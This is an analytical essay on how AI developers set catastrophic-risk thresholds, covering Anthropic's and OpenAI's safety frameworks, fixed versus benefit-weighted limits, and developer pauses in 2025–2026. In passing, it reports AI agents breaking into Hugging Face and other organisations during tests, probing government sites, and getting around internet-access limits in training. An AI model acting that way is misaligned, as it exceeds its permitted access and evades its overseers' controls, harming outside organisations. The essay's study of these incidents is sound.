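The question came up again in Paris in February 2025, when the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together AI companies, researchers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, several participants doubted that AI could have numerical limits like aviation's, because AI systems keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded accidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss limits. Participants warned that a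 precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it. They did not settle what should happen when a developer crosses a threshold.

### Anthropic's move from an acceptable level to a risk-benefit judgement

Anthropic's written rules have moved away from a fixed limit. In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The policy didn't give that level as a probability, but it specified which safeguards each capability required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also included a commitment to pause.

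Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, removed the unconditional promise. In version 3.4, dated July 2026, Anthropic separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry-wide measures. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

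Under Anthropic's new policy, both benefits and rivals can justify more risk. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, which must explain whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument, it must also describe its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

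In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it either has a strong argument that it can contain the danger or loses its lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own measures are weaker.

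Anthropic's promise about a lead applies when a developer has the least reason to rush. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader far ahead chooses full safety out of self-interest, and the danger comes from close races. Anthropic's promise about matching competitors resembles the strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm keeps to a safe pace as long as the other does. But Anthropic requires strong evidence about every competitor, so a single secretive developer could release it from the promise. The company says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

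The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post says that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving readers the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a critic replied that the old text clearly read as unconditional, and called the change to a conditional policy "massive". thezvi's October 2026 essay, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a similar complaint from another critic, Nathan Calvin, but also notes that Anthropic has made costly choices for safety, such as delaying a model.

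Anthropic could drop its old promise whenever it chose, so replacing it with an openly conditional one lost less protection than the wording suggests. But the change also removed the embarrassment of breaking a public promise, which is one of the few things that can make a company keep to a voluntary limit.

### OpenAI's thresholds and its rules for Europe and California

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Before deploying a model at the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. At the Critical level, the company must also control the danger during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards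 for that level.

As written, the halt does not depend on how much the model is worth. But "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached, and OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that advises on safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025), a news story from April, reported that OpenAI might also change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system.

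OpenAI and Anthropic partly avoid the problem of a moving baseline by comparing their models with older technology, so a rival's release doesn't make a dangerous capability count as harmless. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice more help in making a known biological weapon than the tools available in 2021 did. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon gives, as an example baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

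Suppose ten models come out one after another, each adding 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and the limit on added risk is 0.25 points. If each developer compares its model with those already available, all ten pass and the total risk rises by 2 points. If everyone compares the total risk with the level in 2021, the second model exceeds the limit. But a fixed baseline determines only when a model counts as dangerous, so a company can still use its rivals' behaviour to justify weaker safeguards afterwards.

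In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, Constantin reported that the company was revising its safety framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The revision could tighten or loosen the limits, but either way it shows a weakness of voluntary rules, since a company can rewrite its own threshold just as a model reaches it.

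OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It addresses California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The harms it covers are smaller, including any single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards.

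OpenAI's explanation of how it decides whether to accept the remaining risk covers the scale and probability of harm, its safeguards and a margin of safety, but not benefits or competitors. The company must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion. As written, this policy is closer to a fixed limit than Anthropic's, but OpenAI still chooses the level and defines it by what models can do rather than by a probability.

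Google DeepMind and Meta have also published safety frameworks with thresholds. Google had already stated a benefit-weighted rule in 2018, when it promised to go ahead with a risky application only if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues call this a very vague risk threshold, because the outcome depends on how Google measures benefits and risks.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals more with supervision than with levels of risk. It covers controls, audits and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in September 2026. An auditor can check whether a company kept to its own limit, which helps much more if the limit is strict and clear than if the company has only promised to weigh the benefits.

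### One decision under each kind of rule

Suppose that everything society has is worth 1,000, that a catastrophe would destroy all of it, and that value is proportional to money. An AI system would add 2 if it succeeded, with an estimated 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe. A few years later, a more powerful system would add 20, with an estimated risk of 1 percent. Both the gain from success and the estimated risk are ten times larger.

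Under the break-even formula, society should accept a risk of up to 2/1,002, or 0.2 percent, for the first system and 20/1,020, or about 2 percent, for the second. The table's 0.5 percent limits are hypothetical, while the 0.01 percent limit is the 1 in 10,000 risk that British nuclear regulators treat as unacceptable.

| Rule | First system: gain of 2, risk of 0.1% | Second system: gain of 20, risk of 1% |
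|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 0.01% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Fixed limit of 0.5% | Go ahead | Refuse |
| Ceiling of 0.5%, with ALARP below it | Go ahead once further precautions cost too much | Refuse |
| Benefit-weighted limit | Go ahead, limit 0.2% | Go ahead, limit 2% |
| Added risk of at most 0.5%, no similar rival | Go ahead | Refuse |
| Added risk of at most 0.5%, rivals already cause nine tenths of the risk | Go ahead, added risk 0.01% | Go ahead, added risk 0.1% |

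The marginal-risk clause doesn't mention the prize, but a larger prize can still loosen it by attracting more developers, each of whom raises the risk that the others can treat as unavoidable. In the last row, a developer of the second system goes ahead because the system adds only 0.1 percentage points of risk. If ten developers reason the same way, society runs a 1 percent risk that it would have avoided if all ten had refused.

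The company frameworks don't give a definite answer, because none of them uses a probability. OpenAI's response would depend on why the risk rose. If the second system had reached the Critical level, the company would have to stop until it had specified safeguards, however large the gain. If the risk rose because many more people were using a model whose capabilities hadn't changed, the increase wouldn't trigger any threshold. Anthropic would have to explain in a Risk Report why a gain of 20 was worth a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, and it could continue under its policy if its leaders found the explanation convincing.

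### The case for letting the limit rise with the benefit

In the example, a fixed limit of 0.5 percent allows the system worth about 1 after subtracting the expected loss from a catastrophe, and forbids the one worth about 9.8. If the second system's benefits include cures for common diseases, forbidding it leads to deaths that those cures would have prevented. People accept more risk for a larger benefit in medicine, and Fischhoff's respondents also tended to allow more risk for more beneficial activities.

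Setting a fixed risk threshold still requires weighing risk against benefit. A regulator that sets the limit at 0.5 percent has implicitly decided that no likely benefit justifies a 0.6 percent risk, usually while knowing little about the benefits. If it guesses badly, people will press it to change the limit, which may not last if nobody believes in it.

Anthropic also argues that one developer's strict limit can be useless, or even harmful, if rivals ignore it. The race models support this only partly, since rivals in Gan's baseline also slow down when one company almost stops its research. But Gan doesn't model the case where the company that stops was doing the most useful safety research, which is central to Anthropic's argument.

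### The case for a limit that stays put

A benefit-weighted limit depends on an estimate of the benefits, and the developer who stands to gain usually makes that estimate. In the example, if the second system's true gain is 10 instead of 20, the highest acceptable risk falls to 0.99 percent, and launching it becomes a slight mistake. Doubling the fallback to 2,000, with the gain still at 20, has the same effect. A rule that includes the growing prize but not the growing fallback would therefore loosen as society got richer, although the growth models suggest that it should tighten.

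A larger overestimate does much more harm. If the second system adds only 2, launching it at a 1 percent risk loses about 8 on average, compared with a gain of 9.8 if it adds the promised 20. Relying on the benefit estimate is therefore better on average than refusing only if claims of a tenfold gain are true at least 45 percent of the time. A regulator that has seen many exaggerated forecasts about new technologies could reasonably keep a fixed limit, even if it agrees that larger benefits justify more risk in principle.

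Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that choosing a limit in advance prevents motivated reasoning about what is acceptable. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model, and sees a rival close behind, is poorly placed to judge how much risk is acceptable. A limit chosen years earlier, before anyone knows who will win, avoids this problem. But whoever sets the limit must be unable to change it easily, which is why a law or a regulator can provide a stronger commitment than a company policy.

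A fixed limit shifts some of the temptation from accepting more risk to underestimating it. A developer with a 0.5 percent limit and a 1 percent estimate has a strong reason to look for a lower estimate, and the reason grows with the prize. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among assessors. For a biological attack, separate people would judge the increase in risk at each step, from the idea to the release, so that none of them could easily steer the final estimate.

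Splitting the estimate works less well if all the assessors err in the same direction. Suppose the risk is the product of the probabilities of five steps, and each assessor's figure is a fifth too low. A true risk of 1 percent is then estimated at 0.33 percent, and the system passes. The assessors therefore need to be independent of the developer as well as of each other. Koessler and colleagues also suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or make their own.

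The example also treats society as one person who both takes the risk and receives the gain. Suppose half the world's people would get none of the 20. For them, the launch brings a 1 percent chance of losing everything and no benefit, however large the prize is for others. A ceiling gives them some protection, just as the British nuclear limit protects people living near a power station regardless of how much electricity it sells.

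The two approaches are compatible, because ALARP already combines a ceiling with weighing below it. For AI, the ceiling would protect against exaggerated benefits and unequal shares, while the weighing would stop developers from accepting avoidable risks just because they were under the ceiling. Choosing a ceiling is difficult when estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from a few percent to 75 percent. If the higher estimates are right, a ceiling of 0.5 percent would stop frontier development for a long time, so any government that adopted it would face great pressure to change it.

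### Who would enforce a limit

A government could set a binding limit, and some AI companies now say they want one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace development. He rejects comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's proposal would let regulators block the release, internal use or training of a model whose risks they considered unacceptable.

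This would answer part of the objection that developers judge their own case. It is also stronger than a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, if Calvin, who objected to the draft, is right that it would override much of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model.

Amodei also says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that the benefits are too great to stop development. A regulator that accepted both arguments could judge a 1 percent risk acceptable for one model and a 5 percent risk acceptable for its successor without exceeding its legal powers. To prevent this, the law would have to set a numerical limit, or at least specify whether officials may consider the expected benefits and rivals' progress when they decide which risks are unacceptable.

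## Developers' decisions in 2025 and 2026 as revenues grew

The United States has no such law yet, so the developers still decide how much risk to run. Between early 2025 and December 2026, their revenues grew many times over, and they released some dangerous models, held others back and several times stopped part of their training. Comparing these decisions with revenues is the nearest thing to a real-world test of whether a larger prize changes the risk a developer accepts, but the test is weak because there were only about a dozen decisions and the danger grew along with the prize.

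### Revenue, valuations and decisions

Nobody can observe the prize directly, but a company's valuation is a rough stand-in because it mostly reflects the profits investors expect. Revenue measures the gains the company already receives. AI companies usually quote annualised revenue. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic Files S-1 for ANT IPO with $16.3B H1 2026 Revenue* (2026), Anthropic's share prospectus defines this as usage fees over the past 28 days multiplied by 13, plus monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, this figure is far higher than its actual revenue over the past year.

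Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, $9 billion at the end of that year, $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $47 billion in May, according to company announcements collected in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The prospectus gives a firmer figure of $16.3 billion for revenue in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

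OpenAI's figures are less certain. Its finance chief said annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in mid-August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. A rise of about $30 billion in under seven weeks is hard to believe, so the last two reports may not measure the same thing.

Valuations rose even further. Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of more than $60 billion in early 2025, according to a magazine feature reposted on Readwise. It went public on 19 November 2026, and its value reached $2 trillion that day before settling at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

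| Date | Size of the prize | Basis for the figure | Decision about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic: valuation above $60 billion | Press report | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: $14 billion a year, valuation $380 billion | Company statement | Anthropic drops its pause pledge but holds back its Mythos model |
| May–June 2026 | Anthropic: $47 billion a year, valuation $965 billion | Company statement | Anthropic stops holding Mythos back |
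| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI: above $40 billion a year | Press report | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 31 August 2026 | Anthropic: above $65 billion a year | Reuters, one unnamed source | Anthropic pauses riskier training environments and halts outside cyber evaluations |
| Early September 2026 | OpenAI: no new figure | None | OpenAI releases Astra, its first model at the Critical level, with restricted hacking functions |
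| Mid-September 2026 | Meta: no comparable figure | None | Meta says it delayed its Muse model |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI: near $70 billion a year, seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation | Unnamed sources | OpenAI pauses training again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic: valuation about $1.5 trillion in late October | Unnamed investors | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
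| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic: market value about $1.3 trillion | Share price | Anthropic delays its next model and holds back general releases |
| 2 December 2026 | OpenAI: no new figure | None | OpenAI offers its Astra models to more customers |

The table omits delays that the government imposed, because they are not evidence of how much risk the companies themselves would accept. June export controls delayed Anthropic's newest models. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026).

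### How the pauses came about

In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, Gonzales (2026) reported in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI cited two reasons for the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Early evidence then suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

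On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later but kept its strongest hacking functions from most customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that this would also block some legitimate security work.

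Later that month OpenAI again stopped training its latest models after its agents probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, instead attributed the pause to a 20 September training run in which an agent got around limits on its internet access. On 28 September, OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By early December, however, OpenAI was offering a newer version, 6.2, on a coding platform owned by SpaceX, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

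In July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic found that its models had hacked three organisations. In November, it moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from that month to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

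### How leaders weigh the prize against the danger

AI companies' leaders discuss the prize and the danger together, but they rarely say how much risk a given prize would justify. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap", according to Quartz.

In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing the automated development of AI (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down then. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*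 (2026) reports that developers increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary but that none of them can risk slowing down alone.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wanted to build AI but thought building it too fast would be reckless. He came to favor slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

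He argues that developers could slow down without giving up much of the prize. An extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, he says, and if companies slowed together, they would keep their commercial advantage and America's lead. In the terms of the timing models, he thinks the risk falls quickly with time and that companies would lose little by waiting if they coordinated.

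Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed a few days later. According to ETV Bharat, he saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown and pointed to Meta's delay of Muse. Companies wouldn't need an agreement if they held back dangerous models anyway, but one delay doesn't show that Meta would hold back a model for long enough to lose the lead.

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They would raise the limit as safety methods improve, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A developer with a fixed risk tolerance behaves this way in the simple model of safety gains. Amodei's proposal that regulators require stronger safety standards at higher capability levels works similarly. Neither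 company proposed accepting more risk as the benefits grow.

OpenAI also said it would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control by building it. This rules out accepting a guaranteed loss of control, however large the prize, but leaves open whether a 1 percent chance would be acceptable.

After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent, as Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported. The estimate doesn't show that the colleague would accept that risk. Someone who believes the odds are that high may stay at a developer because they think their work lowers them.

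### Whether tolerance rose with the prize

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic loosened its safety policy in steps, each at a higher valuation. In October 2024, the company replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones, and SaferAI, which grades AI developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pause commitment, the same month it raised $30 billion.

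The pattern would have appeared even if the prize had no influence, because Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily until October 2026 that the company made almost every decision before then at a higher valuation than the previous decision. Anthropic also paused riskier training in August 2026, when its valuation was far higher than in February, so the same reasoning would imply that a larger prize makes it more careful.

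In October 2026, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back Mythos, its strongest model, from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The company was therefore withholding Mythos when it weakened its written promise in February. Its annualised revenue more than tripled between February and May, so it could afford this caution.

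OpenAI released Astra at a higher declared risk level than its earlier models, which seems to be better evidence of a growing tolerance for risk but does not establish it. The declared level, Critical, describes what a model can do without safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before the release. Customers may have faced either more or less danger from Astra than from earlier models, and OpenAI has published no probability of catastrophe for Astra or its predecessors.

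The prize may have more influence on decisions about AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei nevertheless rejects building the next model with no human involvement as "dangerous and ill-advised".

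Anthropic's own rule is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable, with exceptions for safety work. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the one he wants for every company. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The difference is better evidence that rivalry loosens a developer's limits than that a larger prize does, because a company with the same expected profits and no rivals could wait the full 90 days.

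### Whether companies with more to lose became more careful

Under the break-even formula, a developer should accept less risk if what it already has grows faster than what it hopes to win. Anthropic's valuation was about 60 times its annualised revenue in early 2025, 27 times in February 2026 and 21 times in May. In late November it was about 19 times the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Revenue therefore grew faster than expectations, which should have made the company more careful. Most of the voluntary pauses came late in the period.

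The ratio is only a rough guide. Investors set a valuation by averaging over success and failure, so it can rise because they think the danger has fallen. The valuation also leaves out extinction. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds perform the same if AI kills everyone, so an investor choosing between them has no reason to consider that outcome.

Disasters short of extinction matter to shareholders. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower releases and lost trust among business customers as ways a safety failure could cost them money. These potential losses could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic became more careful about hacking while they were preparing to sell shares. That change would not show that they had also become more careful about extinction, which no court could punish.

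Selling shares also protects people's gains if the company fails. Anthropic's founders received nearly $2 billion from the November sale, according to UNN. Like the founder with savings in the simple calculation, they would keep this money if an accident ruined the company, so they have less to fear from a disaster short of extinction. Investors probably can't force them to hurry. Anthropic must legally balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, and the founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the ordinary votes, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

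Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, which makes it easier to delay pretraining. But it has also agreed to pay about $450 billion for computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage quoted by Mowshowitz. Six weeks of those payments come to between $5 billion and $7 billion. The six-week delay costs Anthropic much less than that, because it can use the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

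Google doesn't fit the idea that richer companies are more careful. Its parent, Alphabet, has much larger revenues than Anthropic or OpenAI, yet Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have better safeguards, or may have judged those models less dangerous.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reported that in October some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company gave them financial details. This reduced the expected prize without obviously changing the danger. Anthropic released new Fable and Mythos models two weeks later and then, by the end of November, held back further general releases. That later caution is consistent with accepting less risk when the prize shrinks.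 But by 26 October the company had already decided to delay pretraining, and it plans models many months ahead, so a few weeks of lower valuations may have had no effect.

### Whether rising danger met a steady limit

OpenAI's pauses fit a fixed tolerance better than either kind of change. Each followed new evidence of danger, and the company had written its rules for the Critical level in 2025, before most of its revenue growth. It resumed the August training after strengthening its controls, as a company with a fixed tolerance would. But OpenAI was also rewriting those rules in August, so its tolerance may have changed.

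The companies may also have been responding to what they had noticed rather than to a change in the danger. Anthropic's models had hacked outside organisations before July, but the company discovered this only when it reviewed old tests. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, which Google disclosed in September after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU. During the spring, these developers were running risks they had not measured. A public incident also threatens a company's reputation, so the Hugging Face attack could have forced OpenAI to pause even if its view of the danger had not changed.

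Anthropic's November delay is harder to classify, since Amodei says no incident caused it. Anthropic may have kept the same risk limit and expected its next model to be more dangerous, or adopted a stricter limit. Amodei's phrase "higher standard" suggests that the limit became stricter, but the company has published no measure of risk that would show which explanation is correct.

Developers may also have slowed because their rivals did. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their August pauses within two weeks of each other, and in September Altman endorsed Amodei's call to pace development. This resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But both companies had just suffered similar incidents, which could explain the timing without coordination. They also kept competing over products, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay.

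The delays were small compared with the pace of development. UNN reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without AI's help. At that rate, a year that included a six-week halt would still bring about 21 months of progress at the unaided pace. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, the developers are accepting a substantial risk whether or not their tolerance has changed. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risk very small, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

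Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's latest delay because, as Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside the company saw the original November date. But the company's 26 October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. Since October, METR has had an agreement to evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices. If its evaluators recorded planned dates and risk estimates before each decision, they could tell whether a delay came from a stricter risk limit or a higher risk estimate.
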